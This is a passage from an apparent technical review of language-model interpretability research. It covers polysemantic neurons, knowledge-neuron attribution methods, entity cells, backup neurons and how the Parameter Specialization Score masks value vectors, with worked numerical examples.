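The share judged to have one meaning in GPT-2 XL rose from 1.7% to about 70%, though the model's weights were the same. Better tools explain part of the increase, since Cammarata worked with modern AI systems, and a looser standard may explain some of the rest. With a sample of 500, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the definition of "one meaning" affects the result far more than sampling error does.

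Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds this definition too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "do it yourself" neuron shows the problem. Each step in its history makes sense, but enough such steps can connect almost any two topics.

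Cammarata accepts that the number depends on the definition, including how much weak activity one counts and whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata considers the exact share less important than why things end up in the same neuron, which the essay attributes to their being similar in some respect relevant to the network.

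Testing whether a description predicts what a neuron does can partly settle the dispute. Cammarata and others at Goodfire tried this in a follow-up. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token. Given a description, a second model could distinguish texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

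The second result is better evidence because random texts make the first test easy to pass. If a neuron were active only on texts about Lyon, the description "French cities" would still separate those texts from random ones almost perfectly. To show that the neuron is specific to Lyon, one would have to compare its activity on texts about Lyon and Marseille. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons really are polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes.

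They also found that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. That supports interpreting neurons by the texts that activate them most strongly, but the remaining 7.8% would still be about 27,000 activations at each step in a model with as many neurons as Llama-2-7B.

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding some of a neuron's behavior doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something different in combination with others. The hypothetical neurons for French cities and capital cities are a harmless example. Their individual descriptions are accurate but leave out that the two neurons together produce "Paris".

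### Do bigger models have narrower neurons?

Cammarata also claims that bigger models learn narrower neurons. If that is right, it would fit with Hong and colleagues' finding that more capable models have more specialised value vectors.

The clearest evidence comes from image models. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The small models had neurons for broad categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large models had separate neurons for specific cars. Neurons were interpretable at every size, so the main difference was how broad their meanings were.

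The two language-model audits are much weaker evidence for the claim. The share with one main meaning rises from about 70% in GPT-2 XL to about 90% in the much larger Qwen3-32B, but the models also differ in architecture and training data. A single meaning can also be broad, as with a neuron for all European cities.

Counting poles makes the comparison even less direct, because Hong and colleagues measure whole value vectors, which cover both poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, each pole has one main job in 81% of neurons, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

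Still, Hong and colleagues' test should give different results under Cammarata's account and under superposition. If Cammarata's account is right, the subjects that share a value vector should be related, like a group of French cities. Under superposition, they could be unrelated, such as a jazz musician and a chemical element, so masking the vector would also harm the model's answers to unrelated questions, and the specialization score would be lower.

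### When a neuron is active and what it adds

Most of the evidence about polysemantic neurons concerns the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked instead at what neurons add to the state. They used the J-lens to read the output side of neurons, then checked the readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

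A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This is surprising because Geva and colleagues suggested that lower layers might use a different space, although the two studies examined very different models.

In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the same name, "John", on two seemingly unrelated questions. One is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. The neuron's coefficient is negative in both cases, so "John" lies in the direction opposite to its value vector. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, and an automatic description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name.

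Like the neuron for "green" in Olah's example, this one has a clear meaning but isn't narrow. Masking it could weaken the model's knowledge of both hacking tools and the Bible. Neurons that contribute a common name, a year or a nationality will often be similarly broad, since thousands of unrelated people share each of them.

The output readings also have some practical value. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons picked partly by their outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to a model's state steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The readings therefore reflect some of what neurons do, at least for broad themes such as harmfulness.

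### From a theme to a fact

A neuron can have one theme without storing any particular fact about it. Cammarata's Titanic neuron, for example, has a single value vector that stays the same whatever the question. The model should answer "1912" when asked what year the ship sank, and "White Star Line" when asked which company owned it. If the neuron is equally active for both questions, it adds the same vector to the state each time, so something else must account for the different answers.

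The neuron might only mark the text as being about the Titanic, and neurons in later layers might turn that into a year or a company. Its value vector might contain traces of both answers, from which later layers select one. Or the neuron might be active for only one of the questions, and so be tied to a fact as well as to a theme. Looking at the texts that activate the neuron most strongly cannot show which of these is true, because in all three cases it would be active on texts about the Titanic.

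Changing the activations and observing how the answers change is more informative, and the results so far suggest that each fact depends on several neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the recall was interpretable even though it was spread out. The table with Lyon, Paris and Rome shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

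SAEBench includes a related test, RAVEL, which tries to change one attribute of a subject, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. In Ye and colleagues' results for autoencoder features in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the intended attribute changed in only 0.2% of cases, while the other attributes stayed the same in 98.5%. The second figure is weak evidence of precision, because an edit that has almost no effect will also leave other attributes unchanged. Ye and colleagues report the same imbalance for neurons, so features that people can easily label were poor tools for editing individual facts.

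Some facts may still depend on very few neurons, and models may still contain "entity cells", neurons dedicated to a single person or place. But a label such as "Titanic" is only a reason to investigate a neuron. Testing whether the model's knowledge that the Titanic sank in 1912 depends on that neuron requires changing the neuron and checking whether the model still gives the right year.

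## Whether a single fact can be traced to a few neurons

A large model has too many neurons to test one by one for every fact, and a fact may depend on several of them together. Researchers therefore score the neurons, then change only those with the highest scores. Scoring methods differ in what they measure, which explains much of the disagreement about whether facts are stored in specific places.

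### Integrated gradients

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for the neurons that express one fact. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer when one neuron's coefficient has the value w. The neuron's score is

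Attr = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal coefficient on this prompt, and P′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes with the coefficient. In practice, Dai and colleagues raised the coefficient from zero to w̄ in 20 steps, averaged the gradients and multiplied the average by w̄.

Using a single gradient would take less computation but can misstate the neuron's effect. Suppose that "Dublin" and "Cork" are the only possible answers, that "Cork" scores 1 higher without the neuron, and that each unit of the neuron's coefficient adds 2 to the score of "Dublin". With a coefficient of 2, "Dublin" scores 3 higher and has a probability of 95%, compared with 27% without the neuron. The probability hardly responds to further changes in the coefficient there, so multiplying the final gradient by the coefficient gives only 0.18. Averaging the gradient as the coefficient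 rises from 0 to 2, then multiplying by 2, gives 0.68, the difference between 95% and 27%.

As written, the formula always equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by masking that neuron alone. The score therefore includes any effect the neuron has on the answer, including effects through later layers. A neuron that makes any city name more likely in the blank would score high even if it were unrelated to Ireland.

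Dai and colleagues tried to exclude neurons that respond to something other than the fact itself by using several wordings of each fact, about nine on average. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only those selected for most of the wordings, starting from a threshold of 70%. This removes neurons that respond to a particular phrase. But if the answer is a city, a neuron that responds to city names in general would remain, because every wording asks for a city.

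The procedure left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. This average is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each relation until the average was between 2 and 5. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09.

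Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose neurons for each fact. Masking those neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their coefficients raised it by 31%. When they chose neurons by the size of their coefficients, masking lowered the probability by only 1.5%. Integrated gradients therefore finds influential neurons, but about 71% of the answer's probability typically remained without them.

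Dai and colleagues also measured how active the neurons were on text from the web. They replaced the answer with a blank in texts that contained both the subject and the answer, and replaced a random word in texts chosen only for containing the subject. The average coefficient was 0.485 in the first group and 0.019 in the second. This difference seems to show that the neurons respond to the fact and not just to its subject, though a neuron that is active wherever a city name is missing could produce much the same difference.

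### Change in the answer's log-probability

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used a score that needs no gradients. It relies on the projection described earlier, in which the model's final matrix turns an intermediate state into word probabilities. If h is the state that enters a layer, A is the output of attention and mv is the neuron's coefficient times its value vector, the neuron's score for the answer w is

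log p(w | h + A + mv) − log p(w | h + A)

The score measures how much the neuron directly raises the answer's probability at that point in the model. It misses a neuron that only activates other neurons in later layers. It can also be high for a neuron that promotes a whole category rather than the specific fact. Suppose the only candidates are "Paris" and "Rome", each with a logit of 1, and "the", with a logit of 2. "Paris" then has a probability of 21%. A neuron that adds 2 to the logits of both capitals raises "Paris" to 42%, so it gets a score of 0.69, the increase in log-probability, even though it does nothing to distinguish Paris from Rome.

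Yu and Ananiadou tested the score on GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, using questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. In Llama-7B, masking the ten feed-forward neurons with the highest scores lowered the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2%. Masking the ten with the largest coefficients raised it slightly, to 22.9%, so a large coefficient is a poor guide to a neuron's role in a fact.

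Ten neurons were not enough to remove the answer. Yu and Ananiadou also treated attention layers as sums of neuron-like parts. When they masked the top 200 of these and the top 100 feed-forward neurons in Llama-7B, the answer's probability fell by 99.6%. Masking 300 at random lowered it by about 0.1%. The comparison shows that the chosen parts matter a great deal for the question, but it doesn't show whether they also matter for other questions.

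Many of the neurons that rank highly for a fact probably aren't specific to it. For questions about months, 95 neurons were among the top 300 for more than half of the questions. For languages, the number was 13. One neuron in GPT-2 large promotes countries including Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and Ireland, much like the neuron for capitals in the example.

Yu and Ananiadou looked for neurons with indirect effects by taking the dot product of each neuron's output with the input weights of the high-scoring parts. Masking the top 1,000 of these "query neurons" in the lower layers also reduced the answer's probability by about 95%. Few query neurons recurred across questions of the same type, so the neurons that help identify what a question is about may be more specific than those that promote the answer.

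### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (April 2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for neurons specific to a subject and found the strongest evidence so far that a single neuron can matter. They called these neurons "entity cells", after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person.

They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", which keep the subject and vary what the text asks about it. They recorded every neuron's coefficient at the last token of the name and expressed it as z, the number of standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. The score is

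S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

If z is 10 on one prompt and 12 on another, the mean is 11, the standard deviation is 1 and the score is 121. If z is 20 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, the mean is still 11, but the standard deviation is 9 and the score drops to about 13. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate for that subject.

A neuron scores higher if it responds strongly and steadily to the name, but it doesn't score lower for responding to other names too. A neuron that responds to politicians in general could therefore get the top score for Trump. The top neuron can also be one that responds to a particular word. In the published list, Japan and the Empire of Japan have the same neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the coefficients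 there. Some neurons are more than word detectors, though, because the method found the same Paris neuron when the name was written in several scripts, and the same Obama neuron for most misspellings of "Barack Obama".

Yona and colleagues applied the method to 200 popular subjects in Qwen2.5-7B, and 99% of the winning neurons were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. To suppress a neuron, they multiplied its coefficient by a negative number, down to −3. For Obama's neuron, this reduced a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons, or 66%, had a substantial effect specific to their subject. But multiplying by −3 is a stronger intervention than masking, because it pushes the state in the opposite direction instead of removing the neuron's contribution, so it can damage recall even if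 the model could recall the facts without the neuron.

In a second test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the model's state at that position to the average for all subjects, and activated one subject's neuron. They used 109 questions for which the first token of the correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens when the name was present. Activating the correct subject's neuron returned that token to the top five for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% for another subject's neuron. A single neuron was enough for 74 of the 131 subjects that had passed the suppression test, or 37% of the original 200. This count is somewhat optimistic because they tried nine activation strengths for each subject and reported the best.

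Yona and colleagues think that an entity cell only marks the subject, as the Titanic neuron might, and that later layers retrieve the facts from circuits spread over many components. If so, an entity cell can be specialised for one subject without storing any single fact about it.

The results were much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Subjects that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of these, subjects that also passed the activation test with up to five neurons |
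|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 subjects, so instruction tuning barely changed the pattern. Results were weaker for the newer Qwen3-8B, with 42 subjects passing a combined filter. Yona and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5's training data might explain why the effect is clearest in that model, but they didn't test this. Their method may also suit Qwen2.5 unusually well, because it ranks neurons one at a time and could miss subjects that another model identifies by a combination of neurons. In OLMo, suppressing a subject's neuron also affected the comparison subject, which suggests that OLMo's neurons are less selective.

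### Rewording the question

If a fact has its own neurons, asking about it in different words should lead to the same ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o reword each one four times, and applied Dai and colleagues' method to every version. It identified 15.3 neurons per prompt on average, and two wordings of the same fact shared 37.3% of their neurons. (The paper's introduction gives 27.5%, but its results section and summary table give 37.3%.) The overlap was 32.7% for a method that locates whole layers and 7.2% for one that locates chains of connected components. Huang and colleagues call this a test of fidelity and conclude that individual facts have no fixed location.

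An overlap of 37.3%, or about six of 15 neurons, is low for a fixed location but far above chance, since two random sets of 15 neurons out of hundreds of thousands would almost never share one. Dai and colleagues would have kept only neurons like these six, because they discarded any that didn't recur across wordings. Their four neurons per fact are therefore compatible with Huang and colleagues' result. But that result does rule out the possibility that the full set of credited neurons belongs to the fact alone.

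A second test, of reliability, compared the located neurons with random ones. Doubling the located neurons' coefficients raised the answer's probability for 85.1% of prompts, compared with 72.3% for the same number of random neurons. Setting them to zero lowered the probability for 72.4% of prompts, fewer than the 82.6% for random neurons. These percentages count only the direction of the change, so a drop from 50% to 49.9% counts as much as a drop from 50% to 5%. Yu and Ananiadou measured the size of the drop for neurons chosen by their own score, and found that these neurons removed nearly all of the answer's probability while random ones had almost no effect.

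In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewording a fact changes which neurons are credited with it, using three models and three attribution methods. For each fact, they divided the number of neurons credited for at least two wordings by the number credited for any wording, and called the fact inconsistent if the result fell below a threshold. With a fixed threshold, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B were inconsistent under all three methods.

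This measure is strict because every extra wording can add neurons to the denominator. Suppose each of eight wordings has 15 credited neurons, six shared by all eight wordings and nine that occur only once. The result is 6 / (6 + 72), or about 0.08, even though 40% of each wording's neurons are shared. But the inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B averaged only 0.03, so their wordings must usually have shared fewer neurons than in this example.

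Masking gave similar results. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons credited for one wording of an inconsistent fact in Llama-3-8B, their measure of successful erasure was 0.34 for that wording but only 0.04 for the others. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score for the other wordings to 0.40, but more than doubled perplexity, a measure of the model's error in predicting ordinary text. The researchers conclude that the neurons are associated more with the question than with the fact, and that attention determines which ones the model uses.

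### Shared abilities

Huang and colleagues argue that abilities, unlike individual facts, can be traced to particular neurons. They averaged each neuron's attribution score over a whole dataset, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and selected the neurons with extreme averages. When they did this separately for two halves of GSM8K, the two sets of neurons in Llama-2-7B overlapped by 96.4%.

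Comparing 96.4% with 37.3% is biased against individual facts, because the first figure comes from averages over hundreds of examples, which cancel out the peculiarities of each prompt, while the second comes from single sentences. Averaging a fact's scores over hundreds of wordings would probably give a more stable set too.

Masking provides better evidence that abilities can be traced to particular neurons. In Llama-2-13B, masking the neurons located with an emotion-labelling dataset reduced accuracy on that task from 32.0% to 0.3%, while masking random neurons reduced it only to 31.0%. Masking shows little about mathematics, because Llama-2-7B scored 0% on GSM8K and Llama-2-13B scored 0.4% even before masking. Training was more informative for mathematics. After ten passes over the data, Llama-2-7B reached 25.8% on GSM8K when only the located neurons were trained, compared with 5.3% when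 the same number of random neurons were trained.

Huang and colleagues found a relatively high overlap between the neurons located for mathematics and those located for emotion. They suggest that both tasks require skills such as comprehension and answering multiple-choice questions. The neurons may therefore serve something broader than mathematics or emotion, and could partly reflect the form of the task. Even if every question in a dataset uses the same neurons, each fact could also use additional neurons of its own.

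### The same neurons for every fact

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026) argues that supposed knowledge neurons direct the model's predictions rather than store facts. Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to 20 factual prompts in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt from the last of its 12 layers. Eight neurons recurred in 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". Neurons that stored particular facts should have differed from prompt to prompt.

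Masking the 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh explains that these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". This helps with most text but makes the prediction worse when the next word should be "Paris".

The increase is surprising because, by Dai and colleagues' formula, masking a neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability. Either the top 20 included neurons with negative scores, or masking many neurons together has a very different effect from masking them one by one. Either way, the neurons influence the answer, but this is not evidence that they store it.

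Balogh's experiment differs from the original in ways that could explain its opposite result. Dai and colleagues searched all layers of BERT, required the neurons to recur across wordings and kept about four per fact. Balogh searched one layer and took 20 neurons for each prompt, even if some scored very low. Requiring recurrence across wordings wouldn't have removed Balogh's eight neurons, since they appeared for nearly every prompt. But in BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, so general-purpose neurons can't have made up most of those selected.

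Balogh also tested whether the last feed-forward layer could produce answers by itself. For 160 factual prompts, its contributions put the right word among the top ten only 18 times. It did well when the context left few options, such as "second" after "300,000 km per", but ranked "Paris" 6,092nd for a prompt about France. But by the last layer, the rest of the model has usually produced a good set of candidates, and Balogh accepts earlier findings that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers. None of the other 11 layers was organised the same way. The results are therefore good evidence against facts being stored in the last layer of one small model, but only weak evidence about the middle layers of larger models.

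*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that methods designed for editing facts can also change certain grammatical patterns, and called the idea of knowledge neurons "at best, an oversimplification". If the same methods work on grammar, using them to change a fact doesn't show that the edited neurons store knowledge in particular.

### Backup neurons

Masking a neuron can leave the answer unchanged even though the neuron contributes to it, as in the earlier example with Rome and Paris. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes groups of "degenerate" knowledge neurons, where the model loses a fact only when the whole group is masked. For example, a model might need at least one of two neurons to answer "Dodoma" when asked for the capital of Tanzania. The paper reports such pairs in BERT and GPT-2 as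 well as in two multilingual models, so the backups aren't just copies of a fact in different languages.

Attribution scores can understate a neuron's importance when another neuron supports the same answer. Suppose that "Cork" again leads "Dublin" by 1 without two neurons that each add 4 to the score of "Dublin". With both active, "Dublin" has a probability of 99.9%. Masking either one lowers this to 95%, so each gets a score of 0.05 by the integrated-gradients formula. Masking both lowers it to 27%, a loss of 0.73.

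The first study looked only for pairs, because the number of possible groups doubles with every additional neuron. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) allowed larger groups by clustering credited neurons by the strength of their connections to each other. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's clusters lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. The loss rose sharply when the last cluster was suppressed, rather than growing steadily with each one.

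The Dublin example shows that a cluster need not hold a complete copy of the fact. The two neurons could contribute different evidence, such as "a city in Ireland" and "a seat of government", and either might be enough to make the right answer the most likely one. Chen and colleagues distinguish degenerate neurons from redundant ones because each degenerate neuron may also serve other facts, so deleting one that seems spare could damage the model's recall of those facts.

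Backups might also explain some of the variation between wordings, if different phrasings favour different members of the same group.

### Facts carried by attention

The methods above mostly look for facts in feed-forward layers, but attention contributes too. Yu and Ananiadou added up the log-probability scores in Llama-7B separately for the two kinds of layer:

| Type of answer | Attention | Feed-forward |
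|---|---|---|
| Language | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Country | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Capital | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Colour | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Number | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Month | 5.4 | 2.8 |

A study limited to feed-forward neurons would therefore capture less of how models recall languages than of how they recall numbers. However, crediting attention with an answer doesn't show that its weights store the fact. Attention can retrieve an answer with its own weights, as in Nichani and colleagues' small transformers, or it can copy information that an earlier feed-forward layer wrote at the subject's name. Yu and Ananiadou found "query neurons", feed-forward neurons in lower layers that activate the important parts of attention in higher layers, which suggests that attention often copies information in this way.

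Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared attention and feed-forward layers in 17 models. They first used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model loses the answer. It then restores one component's original output and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward layers at the last token of the name had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, early attention layers did.

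A second test gave a different result for Qwen. When Choe and colleagues restored the state but kept attention's output in its noisy form, little of the effect disappeared. They argue that this test doesn't fully suppress attention. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's name, and the result again suggested that Qwen relies on attention. However, this test measured how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject, not whether the model gave the right answer. The evidence that Qwen relies on attention is suggestive but mixed, and backups could explain why the tests disagree.

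The finding seems to conflict with that of Yona and colleagues, who found their clearest entity cells in Qwen's early feed-forward layers. But they examined only feed-forward neurons, so they couldn't have found a larger role for attention. Attention may also act before the entity cells do, since a neuron can respond to "Barack Obama" at the last token of the name only after attention has brought in information from the earlier tokens. The models also differ in size. The Qwen model in Choe and colleagues' main results has 1.5 billion parameters, and the one with entity cells has 7 billion.

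### Where the disagreements come from

The studies disagree partly because they define the relevant neurons differently. Yona and colleagues looked for the neuron that identifies a subject, Dai and colleagues for neurons that make the same answer more likely across different wordings of a prompt, and Yu and Ananiadou for neurons that directly promote the answer. One model could have all three kinds. An early neuron might respond to Obama's name, attention might pass that information on, and hundreds of later components might turn it into "Michelle" or "Hawaii". Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers, and Yona and colleagues found most of theirs in Qwen's first six layers, which is consistent with this sequence.

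A success rate for famous subjects can't serve as an estimate for all the facts a model stores. Yona and colleagues chose 200 popular subjects, including Obama, Paris and *Star Wars*. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, the most frequent and important features were the most likely to get their own neuron, so Obama may have an entity cell while a minor composer shares neurons with many others.

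Models differ even when the method and the facts are the same. Yona and colleagues' procedure succeeded for 75 subjects in Qwen2.5-7B and for five in Llama-3.1-8B. Using tests of rewording, Chen and colleagues classified far more facts as inconsistent in Llama-3-8B than in GPT-2. Their result can be consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding of more specialization in more capable models, because the two studies measure different things. A model could use different neurons for each question about Lyon and still use none of them for jazz musicians. Hong and colleagues' test allows for this because it selects value vectors by comparing their coefficients across groups of questions and doesn't require each fact to have fixed neurons.

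## How parameter specialization is measured

Hong and colleagues measure specialization by masking some of a model's value vectors and testing which knowledge is lost. If the model can no longer answer questions about Lyon but still answers questions about everything else, the masked vectors mattered for Lyon and little else. The Parameter Specialization Score (PSS) expresses this selectivity as one number per model.

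### The SpecWiki questions

The questions come from SpecWiki, a benchmark that Hong and colleagues built from 525 Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each. They sampled 2,400 pages from the 2019 version of Wikipedia and removed those under 1,000 words. They also removed pages on abstract or common-sense subjects, such as "Freedom" and the letter S, and on ambiguous ones, such as "Apple".

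They describe the sample as random, but it includes the articles on Barack Obama, India and Wikipedia. English Wikipedia had roughly six million articles at the time, so a random draw of 2,400 would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of including any given article. Famous subjects are therefore probably over-represented. This could affect the results, because a model may be more likely to have dedicated neurons for famous subjects.

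Hong and colleagues divided the concepts into three groups by page views from 2010 to 2019, as a rough guide to how often training texts mention them. As a check, they counted how often each concept appears in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and found a rank correlation of 0.81 with page views. Some individual counts look wrong, though. *Dark Souls*, a well-known video game, is one of the three least popular concepts, with a popularity of 27 and only 49 appearances in The Pile, while Obama has a popularity of over a million. The listed title is "Dark Souls (video game)", which few people would write in full, so both counts may have missed most references to the game. Errors that affect both counts in the same way would also inflate the correlation.

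GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote questions and correct answers from each article, then added three wrong answers to each question. One question asks where the singer Maluma grew up and offers Bogotá, Cali, Medellín and Cartagena. The model under test sees three solved examples before each question, and the researchers look for its answer in the next 30 tokens. They also use an open-ended format, in which the model gets no options or examples and writes up to 150 tokens. GPT-4o then marks the response. The researchers checked 524 questions by hand and found 522 reasonable.

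Hong and colleagues meant to exclude anything that happened after 2019 from SpecWiki, so that older models wouldn't be at a disadvantage. But one of their published example questions is about the title of Maluma's 2023 album. A model trained before 2023 can't have learned the answer. If SpecWiki contains many such questions, newer models will be more accurate on it for a reason unrelated to how they store knowledge.

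### Ranking the value vectors

To find the vectors for a concept, Hong and colleagues run the model on the ten questions about it and on 50 unrelated questions, ten about each of five other concepts chosen at random. For each neuron *j*, they average the coefficient over the concept questions to get mⱼ, and over the unrelated questions to get m*ⱼ. The contrast between the two is

sⱼ = |mⱼ − m*ⱼ|

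They rank the neurons in each layer by this contrast and mask the value vectors of the top-ranked neurons. Subtracting m*ⱼ keeps general-purpose neurons out of the selection. A neuron that promotes "the" might have a very large coefficient, but if that coefficient is equally large for Lyon and for everything else, the contrast is zero. Unlike gradient-based scores, the contrast doesn't measure whether a neuron affects the answer.

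The table shows how this works for four invented neurons. The longer a value vector is, the more one unit of its coefficient changes the model's state.

| Neuron | Mean coefficient, Lyon questions | Mean coefficient, unrelated questions | Contrast | Length of value vector | Contrast × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
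| D | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Masking the top two neurons removes A and B. Masking A changes little because its value vector is short. Neuron B is less active than usual on questions about Lyon, and ranks high only because the formula uses the absolute difference. Masking it will probably harm answers to the unrelated questions more than answers about Lyon. Neuron C makes the largest extra contribution on Lyon questions, but it stays in the model.

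Both problems probably lower the score, since the mask leaves out some of the vectors that matter for Lyon and includes some that matter for other subjects. Scores can be compared across models only if the problems are about equally severe in each model.

The length of a value vector is also partly arbitrary. In a gated layer, doubling a neuron's linear input vector uⱼ and halving its value vector vⱼ doesn't change the model's output, because the neuron's coefficient doubles to compensate. But the neuron's contrast also doubles, which moves it up the ranking. Two models that give identical answers to every question could therefore get different specialization scores. Weight decay limits this in practice, because for a given product of the lengths of uⱼ and vⱼ, the penalty is smallest when the lengths are equal. Ranking neurons by contrast times the length of vⱼ would remove the problem.

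A high average can also come from a single question. Suppose one neuron has a coefficient of 20 on one Lyon question and 0 on the other nine, while another has 1.5 on all ten. Their averages are 2 and 1.5, so the first neuron ranks higher if both are inactive on unrelated questions. Yona and colleagues' score for entity cells avoids this by dividing by the standard deviation.

For gated layers, the result depends on whether one takes absolute values before or after averaging. Hong and colleagues describe the absolute value of a coefficient as the vector's activation, but their formula takes the absolute value only after averaging and subtracting. If a neuron has a coefficient of 2 on every Lyon question and −2 on every unrelated one, the formula gives a contrast of 4, while taking absolute values first would give 0. If the coefficient is instead 2 on half of the Lyon questions, −2 on the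 other half, and 0 on unrelated questions, the formula gives 0, while taking absolute values first would give 2.

One could also choose vectors by their content. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues used vocabulary projection to find hundreds of "concept vectors", value vectors that encode a concrete concept, in two open models. This method would not select neuron B just for being inactive, but it depends on the projection being readable, which is doubtful in early layers.

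### Masking and scoring

Hong and colleagues leave the first five layers alone, because these handle basic text processing and masking them could stop the model from writing coherently. In every later layer, they mask the top 10% of value vectors, then the top 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. At each level *k*, the model answers the same questions as before. Let Cₖ be its accuracy on the concept questions, Gₖ its accuracy on the unrelated ones, and A its accuracy before masking. The score for one level is

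PSSₖ = |Gₖ − Cₖ| / A

and the model's final score is the average over the five levels:

PSS = (PSS₁₀ + PSS₂₀ + PSS₃₀ + PSS₄₀ + PSS₅₀) / 5

The test leaves the first five layers alone, so it may miss the most specialised neurons. Nearly all of Yona and colleagues' candidate entity cells were in early layers. If those neurons only mark the subject, the PSS mainly measures specialization in the later retrieval of facts. A model could have a separate early neuron for every famous person and still score close to zero.

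The next table compares two invented models that both answer 75% of questions correctly before masking. The robust model loses accuracy gradually as more vectors are masked, while the fragile model does little better than guessing once 20% are masked.

| Share masked | Robust model, unrelated | Robust model, concept | Gap | Fragile model, unrelated | Fragile model, concept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
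| 10% | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

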